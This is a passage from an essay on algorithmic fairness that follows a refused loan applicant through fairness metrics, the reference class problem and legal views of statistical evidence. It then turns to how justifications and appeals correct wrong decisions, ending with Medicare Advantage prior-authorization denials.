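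The lender's base rates show why. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of those who would not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

0.6 = 0.6y + 0.4x (group A)

0.4 = 0.4y + 0.6x (group B)

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the lender knows in advance what everyone will do. Human loan officers face the same constraint, because the theorem applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

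How far a system must depart from the conditions depends on its accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the departures from the three conditions, giving more weight to scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented, and show that the total equals

(mean squared error of the scores) × (group A's share of those who would repay − its share of those who would not)

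For the lender, the second factor is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If its scores have a mean squared error of 0.20, the total is 0.04, and halving the error halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another. This supports Huq's emphasis on accurate systems. But the total can also be small because a departure that favours women cancels one that favours men. Elzayn and Goldin stress that they do not claim such cancelling is ethically acceptable.

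The conflict does not always arise. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a lender can calibrate its scores within each group and still make decisions with equal error rates, because calibration then applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the decisions. When two metrics do conflict, mathematics cannot settle which matters more, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they make no recommendation.

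The choice of metric determines who is compared. Equalized odds compares the applicant with men who would also repay, which suits her complaint. Predictive value parity compares women who got loans with men who got loans, which is useful to a lender that wants to know how far to trust its approvals. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Loi and Heitz argue that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some settings and not in others, so a convincing example from one setting doesn't prove anything about another. A lender that announces it has passed equalized odds has therefore taken a position on which comparison matters, and the applicant can reasonably ask it to defend that position.

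### Comparing her with similar people

Individual fairness can detect a swap because it compares particular people, but their similarity is hard to measure. Say the software gives the applicant a 40% chance of approval and a man with similar finances 65%, a gap of 0.25. They differ mainly in that she works part-time. If the checker treats part-time work as relevant to the loan, the distance between them might be 0.30, which is larger than the gap, so the system passes. If the checker treats it as irrelevant because her income already reflects her hours, the distance might be only 0.05, and the system fails.

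Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that such choices are moral, and gives two examples from university admissions. At one university, software has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university holds Black students back. Another university adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, and its software learns to do the same. Both systems can satisfy individual fairness, given a suitable measure of similarity that takes race into account. A person already needs a view about what is fair to approve of the second system and condemn the first.

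Some researchers hope to learn the measure from many people's judgments about who is similar. Averaging those judgments removes random errors but, as Fleisher points out, not a prejudice that most of the people share.

Sometimes no numerical measure can capture how two people compare. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee that can't decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. The committee treats them as equally far from its ideal student. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points. She is now closer to the ideal, so any numerical measure must put her ahead of Bridget. Yet the committee can reasonably remain undecided, because the extra 20 points don't determine how charity work compares with success in science. A lender that cares only about repayment avoids this problem by judging everyone on that one scale, but a public body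 allocating university places often can't.

Knowing that a lender passed or failed a test for treating similar people similarly doesn't settle whether an applicant has a good complaint. If the lender added the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score, similar people would still have similar scores, so the lender could pass even though everyone had grounds to object. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of this kind forbids any sharp cutoff, including a minimum driving age. A lender with a risk limit of 0.7 would fail because it refuses someone at 0.71 and approves someone at 0.69, although it may only have needed to draw a line somewhere.

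Counterfactual fairness compares the applicant with herself had she been male, instead of with a similar man. She earns 900 euros a month, 100 euros below the required income. Under this definition, the refusal was unfair if the causal model implies that she would have earned 1,050 euros as a man, but fair if it implies 980 euros. Nobody can observe what she would have earned as a man, so nobody can check directly which figure is right.

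Even an accurate model would leave open the moral question of which effects of race or sex a decision may reflect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of race affecting a student's schooling and, through it, the student's test scores. One might require that race not affect admissions decisions in this way. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether the lender should ignore an effect of sex on pay that comes through part-time work. The paper also argues that causal definitions of fairness, like those based on error rates, "suffer from deep statistical limitations."

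### What a passed check proves

A true/false check can be certain. Formal verification, for example, mathematically proves that a program has a stated property for every possible input, including future applicants' files, but the proof covers only that property.

Suppose another lender's software reads an applicant's postcode and never looks at ethnic origin. It approves everyone in the north of a city and refuses everyone in the south. Of 100 applicants from the majority, 90 live in the north, and of 100 from a minority, 10 do. The proof takes one line. If z is the postcode and f the decision, then

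f(z, majority) = f(z, minority) for every z

because f depends on z alone. The verdict is that changing an applicant's recorded ethnic origin never changes the decision. That is true, and the lender approves 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority.

Regoli and colleagues describe Ingold and Soper's investigation of Amazon's same-day delivery in six American metropolitan areas, where the neighbourhoods without the service were often mostly Black. In Boston, Amazon left out the central neighbourhood of Roxbury, where 59% of residents were Black, but served every area around it. Amazon said that neighbourhood demographics had played no part in its choices, but even if that is true, Roxbury's residents still had no same-day delivery.

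A checker could also make the opposite mistake when specifying the property to check. The university that adjusts Black applicants' test scores would fail any check that forbids the use of race. Regoli and colleagues observe that one common way to avoid indirect discrimination is to offer the disadvantaged group better terms, which is a double standard and therefore direct discrimination.

An applicant usually learns more from a failed check on her own file than from a passed one. If changing only her recorded sex turns a refusal into an approval, then her recorded sex affected that decision. The tutor who got an interview by changing a date of birth likewise learned that the date had made a difference. A passed check rules out only the one influence being tested. The refusal could still result from a proxy, a wrong entry in her file, or the lender's choice among equally accurate models.

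### Which group's figure applies to her?

The chance that a refusal was mistaken is 17% for refused women and 24% for everyone the lender refused (25 of 105). It might be 40% for refused women who have paid their rent on time for ten years. The applicant may belong to all three groups, so it is unclear which figure applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises whenever someone wants the probability of a single case that belongs to several groups with different rates.

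Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to criticise a popular argument for calibration. The argument is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups, so a decision-maker can take a score at face value. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a risk score of 8 to eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. It is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8:

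| If one treats Emily as | Her chance of the outcome is |
|---|---|
| a white person | 80% |
| a 20-year-old | 80% |
| a woman | 67.5% |
| a 20-year-old white woman | 70% |

Calibration by race does not show that 80% is the right figure for Emily. The figure for the narrowest group is not clearly right either, because the table includes only three facts. Adding a fourth, such as whether she has a disability, may change her figure again.

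No realistic system can avoid this by being calibrated for every group. If an algorithm makes mistakes, the people it gets wrong form a group for which it is badly calibrated. Researchers have developed methods that calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once. Hu accepts that these methods can improve accuracy, but argues that they make a score mean the same thing for each person only to the extent that they approach a solution to the reference class problem. Hu leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason.

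Hu's argument applies to the lender's reasoning as well as the applicant's. When the lender tells the applicant that 60% of people like her default, it has chosen which people are like her. The lender can defend that choice by showing that its predictions are reliable overall. That is a good reason for a business to use them, but a weaker answer to an applicant who says the lender has put her in the wrong group.

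### Cabs, buses and luck

Courts have faced a version of this problem for decades. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a Mrs Smith, who swerves to avoid a cab weaving across the road at night, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She saw that it was a cab, but not which of the town's two companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, it belonged to. If Red Cab ran six of the ten cabs on the road, it is 60% likely that the cab was red, and a civil claim normally requires only a probability above 50%. Yet most people feel that Red Cab should not have to pay on that evidence alone.

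Thomson's explanation is that Mrs Smith lacks individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the event. A report from a witness who saw a red cab would qualify, because the cab's colour would have caused the report. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the benefit as a kind of "guarantee" that a correct verdict isn't correct by luck. According to the notes, the two kinds of evidence can't differ only in probability, because individualized evidence is often weak and statistical evidence is sometimes strong.

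In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher compare two kinds of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily accept an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable, but they hesitate if the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher attribute the difference to sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the conclusion were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 70% of the buses.

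The swap shows that group metrics are insensitive in this way, since the lender's ratio is 0.79 whether it wronged the applicant or the other woman. A test on the applicant's own file is sensitive, because changing her recorded sex would not have produced an approval if it had made no difference. Proof that one of the defaults belongs to somebody else is also sensitive, which helps explain why Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to have that kind of evidence.

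This is a reason to prefer individual evidence, but it may not be a reason for courts to reject statistics. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a finding of liability or even a conviction. Michael Pardo argues that the law should focus on a different property, called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against Pardo but doubt that theories of knowledge should decide legal policy. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats their warning that only the part of their account about incentives supports conclusions about the law of evidence.

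A bus company gains little from driving carefully if courts make it pay according to its share of the traffic. This argument from incentives is weaker against a lender, because the lender's own decisions produce its ratio, whereas the Blue Bus Company's market share has nothing to do with who caused the accident. A lender that had to pay for a low ratio would try to raise it, but it could do so by approving any 11 more women, and the applicant might not be one of them.

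### Coins and people

Hedden argues that a fair system can fail almost every fairness metric, which makes these metrics less useful to the applicant. In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random, marked with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the rooms play no part in them.

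Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land as often as their marks predict, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Of those who get tails, share wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
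| Of those who get heads, share wrongly predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Of those predicted heads, share who get heads | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven fairness criteria, and this algorithm fails all of them except calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%, not because the algorithm is flawed. Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness, though calibration may be. Lippert-Rasmussen questions even calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

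Calibration can also conflict with a check that the system ignores group membership. In a variation of the coin example, the coins have no marks, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The algorithm has to use the room to be calibrated, and Hedden is inclined to allow this.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the example but question how much it proves. Tossing a single coin a thousand times is enough to estimate its chance of heads. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, or observe one woman's fifties a thousand times to see how often she dies of cancer, so predictions about people use data from other people. Viganò and colleagues think this makes a moral difference, because a person has some claim to be treated as an individual. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) explains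 that other considerations, such as preventing a greater harm, can override this claim, but that the predictions then have to be fair, which metrics can help to ensure.

Hedden tries to extend the argument from coins to loans, saying that it works for any behaviour as long as each person's score matches the probability that this person will behave that way. The reference class problem makes that a large assumption, since the lender knows only how often people in some group repaid. So the reply by Viganò and colleagues shows that Hedden's example does not settle whether a metric is necessary for fairness in most real systems. It does less to show that any particular metric is necessary, and they mostly claim only that one might be.

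### What a metric can do for her

Hedden accepts that failing one of the rejected criteria may still be "prima facie evidence" of unfairness, meaning evidence that counts until someone rebuts it. Its strength depends on how often fair systems fail in the same way. Suppose that 10 of 100 lenders discriminate against women, and that 8 of those 10 have a ratio below 0.8, as do 27 of the other 90. A woman who learns that her lender's ratio is below 0.8 should then raise her estimate that it discriminates from 10% to 23% (8 of 35), although most lenders with such a ratio don't discriminate.

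That is not enough for a finding against the lender, but it is a good reason to require the lender to explain the gap. The lender has the files and the software, while she has only a letter, so it could give an explanation, if there is one, far more easily than she could prove that none exists. If the burden of proof shifted, once she pointed to the ratio, the lender would have to show an acceptable cause for it or lose. This fits Narayanan's view that metrics are "at best diagnostics", which can help people notice discrimination but should never be targets. The drawback is that the 27 innocent lenders would have to explain themselves too.

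A good fairness ratio should not shift the burden back onto the applicant. A lender with a ratio of 0.95 may still have refused her because of somebody else's default. If she can show the mistake, the lender has to deal with it, whatever its ratio.

Metrics are most useful when refused applicants act together. Suppose the lender cannot explain its gap, and a court decides that it should have approved women at the men's rate. At that rate, the lender would have approved the same 42 women and 11 more. Each of the 58 refused women then has an 11 in 58 chance, or 19%, of being one of the 11. None of them could show on her own that she probably lost a loan through discrimination, although 11 of them did. Calculated this way, a refused woman's chance passes 50% only if the lender refused more than twice as many women as it should have. *Causation in Tort* (2007) describes the same obstacle in injury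 cases, where data showing that a defendant raised the risk do not establish what caused a particular person's injury.

Courts do not always insist on that kind of proof. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts treat statistical evidence as sufficient for liability in claims over harmful substances, though they reject it in other contexts. A claim on behalf of all 58 women would not need to identify the 11. The court could divide compensation for 11 lost loans equally among all 58, giving each woman about a fifth of the value of one lost loan. Or it could order the lender to reconsider all 58 applications, which would require somebody to look at each applicant's own file.

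## Whether a justification shows that a decision is right or only wins acceptance

Suppose the lender does look at the applicant's file again. It writes to her that its limit keeps people out of debts they cannot repay and applies to every applicant. She finds this reasonable and drops her complaint. But one of the two defaults in her file belongs to another woman, and without it she would have got the loan.

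A lender's reasons for refusing a loan can satisfy the applicant even when the refusal is wrong. People who think those affected by decisions should receive justifications disagree about whether such reasons are adequate. Some judge a justification by whether its recipient can reasonably accept it, and others by whether it gives the reasons that make the decision correct.

### Reasons the applicant can accept

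For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification is always addressed to someone. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement by exchanging arguments, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's reasoned agreement. No argument is binding on everyone in every setting, so a lender has to look for reasons that the particular applicant could endorse. Tajouri and colleagues describe four kinds, which the lender might use like this:

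| Model | What the justification relies on | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Scientific standards | Our model predicts repayment accurately. |
| Norm-oriented | Legal or moral rules | Credit rules require us to check that you can afford the loan. |
| Expressive | Values the recipient shares | Nobody should have to choose between rent and a repayment. |
| Communicative | Arguments that both sides put forward and test | You say your defaults date from an illness, so let us look at what has happened since. |

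They think the communicative model has particular strengths when the two sides' interests diverge, as a lender's and a refused applicant's do.

This is meant to be more demanding than persuasion, because the applicant's agreement has to come from deliberation. Some of the advice is harder to distinguish from persuasion, though. Tajouri and colleagues allow a norm-oriented justification to cite a rule that played no part in the system's design, provided that the system complies with it. They add that the justification is more powerful when the rule is more widely shared. A lender that had set its limit to protect its profits could therefore defend that limit as consumer protection.

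### University places in France

Tajouri and colleagues apply their framework to French university admissions. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through a national platform called Parcoursup. Its predecessor often used a lottery to choose between equally good candidates for subjects such as medicine and law. France's highest administrative court found that this practice had no legal basis. Parcoursup uses a standard matching algorithm, but each university sets its own criteria, which some apply by hand and others with local software.

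Regional education authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. A single department may get another 500 to 1,000 requests, and universities may respond with standard letters that their lawyers and academics have prepared in advance.

Tajouri and colleagues find that these attempts at justification largely fail. Applicants want advice on which courses to apply for, but the education ministry offers help with using the platform and describes its algorithm. The ministry also points out that the system is lawful, while many families believe a good student has earned a place on their chosen course. Rejected applicants also want to make their case to someone responsible for the course, but rarely can. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair.

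Some of those students may have had no good grounds for complaint. The head of one psychology department admitted that very good candidates can miss out because places are limited. If a course has 100 places and 150 excellent applicants, it must reject 50 of them. Those rejections can be correct even though a letter explaining them is unlikely to convince a family who think that excellence guarantees a place.

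Admission to master's courses has the opposite problem. Tajouri and colleagues cite Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, who report that regulations forbid universities to select master's candidates by grades, but that the director of one law programme told them selection works that way in practice. The official platform then justifies a refusal by citing the candidate's "satisfactory level", since those admitted were rated "excellent". One woman who wanted to become a notary had a very respectable record and internships in the profession, and felt that nobody had considered her plans. If the course did select by grades, a more convincing refusal letter would have left her worse off, because she would have had less reason to look for the breach of the regulations.

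### Reasons that make the decision correct

Babic and colleagues consider a decision justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. This standard does not depend on who receives the justification. They think people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands how it works, much as they trust paracetamol. They also write that agreement does not make a decision right, since slavery would be wrong even if a whole population approved of it.

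Babic and colleagues compare the review of an automated decision to an appeal in an American federal court. The appeals judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what actually motivated the judge. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may lean towards the police, but the ruling stands if the reasons hold up. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for extreme cases such as a bribe.

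Babic and colleagues offer no single test of what makes a decision correct. They suspect that whether to judge the process or the outcome depends on the context. In one of their examples, software ranks 100 people who need a kidney, placing 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking. Yet if a coin toss had set the order, someone could defend it as the result of a neutral process. A lender and a loan applicant could likewise disagree about whether to judge the process or the outcome, and each could call their own position correct.

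Muralidharan and Savulescu also want reasons that show why a decision is correct, and don't think a good track record is enough. A prisoner's family at a parole hearing would not be satisfied to hear that the psychiatrist is usually right about who will reoffend. They would want to know how it could be true that this prisoner is still dangerous. A good reason can even matter more than a better track record. If a system that is right 80% of the time disagrees with one that is right 99% of the time, and its reason exposes a mistake in the other's answer, people should follow the less accurate system in that case.

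Muralidharan and Savulescu concede that people may believe a plausible but bad argument, but reply that any defence of a wrong decision must contain an error of fact or reasoning, so a careful reader has something to find. Their reply holds only when the defence is complete. The lender's letter described the limit accurately. The mistake was in the unstated claim that her record put her over it, and she could not catch an error in a fact that the lender had left out. A justification is useful as a check only if it includes the facts about her as well as the rule.

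### How the dialogue can end

The same problem affects ascertainable fairness, the framework of Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues. In their dialogue between applicant and lender, the good ending is one in which a legitimate justification convinces her. But whether she is convinced and whether the refusal was right are separate matters, so there are four possible endings:

| | She accepts the reasons | She rejects the reasons |
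|---|---|---|
| The refusal is right | The dispute ends, as it should. | She asks for an audit, which supports the lender. |
| The refusal is wrong | The mistake stands, and nobody looks again. | The dispute goes on and may expose the mistake. |

The word "legitimate" is supposed to exclude the bottom-left ending. In the dialogue, though, the applicant herself judges whether the lender's reasons are good enough, and the case closes once she accepts them. The regulator could catch the mistake, but she calls in the regulator only if she is dissatisfied. One remedy would be for the regulator to check a random sample of cases in which people accepted the lender's reasons.

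When an applicant disputes a correct refusal, the dispute takes time and money, but it does no lasting harm to anyone who was entitled to the loan. A lender that judges its decisions by counting satisfied customers would still treat this outcome as a failure, and would treat a wrong refusal that she accepted as a success.

### What explanations do to trust

Most experiments on this subject measure satisfaction of that kind. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study of 859 British adults who imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release, gives these average scores on a seven-point scale:

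| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Confidence in the process rose by 1.4 points, and the intention to appeal fell by 0.8 or 0.9. Even with an explanation, the average participant was still slightly more inclined to appeal than not, scoring just above the scale's midpoint of 4. Explanations worked largely by making people feel that the court respected them, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

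Nobody can say whether these people were right to trust the ruling, because it was imaginary and so neither right nor wrong. The effect on appeals is good news if explanations discourage people with weak cases and bad news if they discourage everyone equally. The lender's figures show how different these can be. Of the 105 people it refused, 25 would have repaid. Suppose that 40% of all those refused would appeal if they heard nothing, and compare two explanations:

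| | Appeals from the 25 wrongly refused | Appeals from the 80 rightly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| A soothing explanation | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| An informative explanation | 15 | 8 | 23 |

Both explanations cut appeals by about half, so a survey asking people whether they intend to appeal would hardly distinguish them. Yet three times as many wrongly refused people appeal after the informative explanation as after the other. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to know which decisions were wrong and compare how people reacted to those with how they reacted to the correct ones.

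Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) also measured perceptions in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They presented 267 people with a loan approval scenario and varied whether there was an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) criticise earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. They argue that an explanation may do little to give people a voice unless it comes with a way to challenge the decision. They propose telling applicants why the developers made their main choices,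 such as which records to train on, so that applicants can object to those choices too.

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the only reason was "to make copies". With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush.

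Applicants may read a lender's letter more critically than people listened at the photocopier, because a refused loan matters more than a short wait. But the photocopier result may carry over to software in some settings. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a program that recommends food and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. They had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

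*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) measured both how much people trusted crime-prediction software and whether that trust was appropriate. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. One format, a hybrid explanation, increased reported trust in the first of two user studies, but no type of explanation improved appropriate trust in either. The participants were judging a tool, not decisions about themselves, so refused applicants could respond differently.

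People also tend to like decisions that go their way. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, allocated university course topics to 329 participants and told some that a lecturer had done it and others that an AI had. The process was identical, and participants' perceptions of it depended on whether they got a topic they wanted, not on who they thought had decided. If the same holds for loans, a lender could improve its fairness ratings by approving more people who cannot repay.

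Evidence from people with something at stake is scarce. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK. The Dublin figures may therefore overstate or understate what a real defendant would feel after losing. The evidence that explanations can increase trust is stronger than the evidence that they increase it only when it is deserved.

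### A fair-looking account of an unfair model

An organisation can win acceptance for an unfair system by giving a misleading but plausible account of it. This is a form of fairwashing, as is picking a flattering metric. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe a bank that refuses Sam, a Black applicant, because his credit score is 680 and the cutoff is 720. The bank refuses white applicants in a similar position only if they score below 660. Either cutoff would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, so a banker who reads one case at a time approves each refusal.

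Sam's score is below 720, as the bank's reason states, so an appeals judge who looked only at his file would probably uphold the refusal. The discrimination becomes visible when someone compares the bank's reasons across cases and finds them inconsistent. Muralidharan and Savulescu therefore recommend regular audits of the reasons. They do not think auditors need to examine the model's inner workings, but auditors need many people's files, which Sam does not have.

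Software can also produce a misleading justification. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) how to search for a short list of rules that closely imitates an unfair model but looks fairer. Suppose a lender's model decides 95 of 100 applications by income alone, and refuses the other five applicants, who earn enough, because they are women who work part-time. A rule based only on income would match 95% of the model's decisions. The lender could truthfully advertise that figure, although all the discrimination is in the other 5%.

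Kolarova and Schmude argue strongly for justifications, but they warn that a justification without factual evidence can be tailored to satisfy its reader while the system discriminates, and that people more readily accept information that fits what they already believe. They want applicants to receive a factual explanation as well, so that applicants can compare what the organisation says it values with what its system does.

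They also want justifications to include arguments on more than one side. Their example is software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. On their sample information sheet, the agency would give arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. A lender that had to print the best objection to the limit it set would find it harder to talk an applicant out of a good complaint, but it would have an obvious incentive to print a weak objection instead.

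### Standards, judges and sanctions

Defenders of justification can reply that these are objections to letting the lender choose its own standard and making the applicant the only judge. Courts allow neither. Tajouri and colleagues cite a definition of accountability, based on Binns's work, under which decision-makers must justify their decisions and may face sanctions if the justification is inadequate. Under that definition, a lender must do more than satisfy the rejected applicant to account for a refusal.

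Even a false reason can be useful if other people can test it. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that says it treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or staff may be missing signs of illness in Black patients, in which case the hospital is not following its own rule. Because the hospital has committed to a reason, outsiders know what to check. They call this a check on power. They also say that justifications can serve as an "opiate for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism. If there is no better case for giving reasons in some setting, they say, society may wish to reconsider the practice.

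How much an applicant should infer from a good justification depends on how often the lender could have produced one for a wrong decision. Suppose the lender can write a plausible letter for all 80 of its right refusals and for 20 of its 25 wrong ones. Of the 100 people who receive such a letter, 20% should have got the loan, compared with 24% of everyone refused, so the letter is almost no evidence that a refusal was right. Then suppose an independent judge with access to the files rejects the lender's reasons in 15 of those 20 wrong cases and upholds all the right refusals. Of the 85 people whose refusals survive, only 5, or 6%, should have got the loan. A justification that has survived this review is good evidence that the refusal was right, even though the lender's wording may be the same as before.

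Sanctions can discourage a lender from giving false reasons in its letters. If a false reason saves the lender 50 euros by avoiding a proper review, and a judge examines one letter in 20 and always spots the false ones, the lender gains on average unless the penalty is at least 1,000 euros. If the judge missed half of the false ones, the penalty would have to be at least 2,000 euros.

None of this guarantees that the public standard is a good one. Kolarova and Schmude describe a project in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food and chose how much weight to give factors such as income and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. Their acceptance is more meaningful than a satisfied reply to a letter, because they had a say in the standard. But it would not show that the algorithm had applied the standard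 correctly on a given day, or that the standard was fair to people who had not taken part.

Kolarova and Schmude also hold that institutions, not the people subject to decisions, should be responsible for establishing whether those decisions are legitimate. An independent judge could then end a dispute without the applicant's agreement. If the second default did turn out to be hers, the judge could uphold the refusal while she still thought the limit was unfair to part-time workers. She would have to take that complaint to whoever sets the standard.

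## Whether challenges correct wrong decisions, and for whom

An independent judge can correct only the refusals that people bring to court. On the day in the table, the lender wrongly refused 25 people. Suppose that 10% of them appeal and that 80% of those who appeal win. On average, 2 of the 25 then get their loans and 23 do not, so 92% of the wrong refusals stand. In general,

share of wrong refusals corrected = share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

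Here that is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%. The share would rise only to 10% if the reviewers never made a mistake, but to 16% if twice as many people appealed to the same reviewers.

The share of appeals that succeed, which many organisations publish, is not the share of decisions that were wrong, though readers easily confuse the two. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 rightly win. Then 8% of the refusals were wrong if the 900 that nobody appealed were all right, and 98% if those 900 were all wrong. The success rate is 80% either way, because it covers only the people who appealed, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest. To narrow the range, somebody has to check refusals that nobody appealed.

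### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

The US government has checked health insurers in this way. More than half of the people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, get their cover from private insurers through the Medicare Advantage scheme. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they can profit by refusing care. Doctors usually have to ask the insurer for approval, called prior authorization, before an expensive treatment.

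The health research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of these appealed refusals. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals, and about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

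KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 six large insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The fall from the earlier figure may not be real, because the newer one leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Readers also cannot calculate how many refusals were reversed, because the rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

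*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts, and doctors where necessary, compared the files with Medicare's coverage rules and estimated that 13% of the refused requests met them. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed, so treating the reversal rate as the error rate for all refusals would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

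About 10 of every 13 wrong refusals were still in place after three months. Those that insurers reversed within that time made up only 3% of all refusals. Yet insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that anyone appealed. There were only a handful of these cases, but they suggest that wrongly refused patients lost more from not appealing than from bad reviews of appeals.

A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives another possible reason. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to approve the ones it receives. In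 two other insurance programmes, where no outside review follows automatically, insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed refusals.

Reversal rates also differ widely by type of care. These figures are for patients leaving hospital, and the last column multiplies the two before it:

| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
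| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as other appeals, but they changed only a slightly larger share of refusals. A 95% success rate gives patients an excellent reason to appeal, but regulators still need to find out about the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed.

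People whose challenges succeeded still lost time. An initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days. In the Inspector General's sample, a woman with womb cancer waited five weeks for a scan her doctor needed to plan her treatment.

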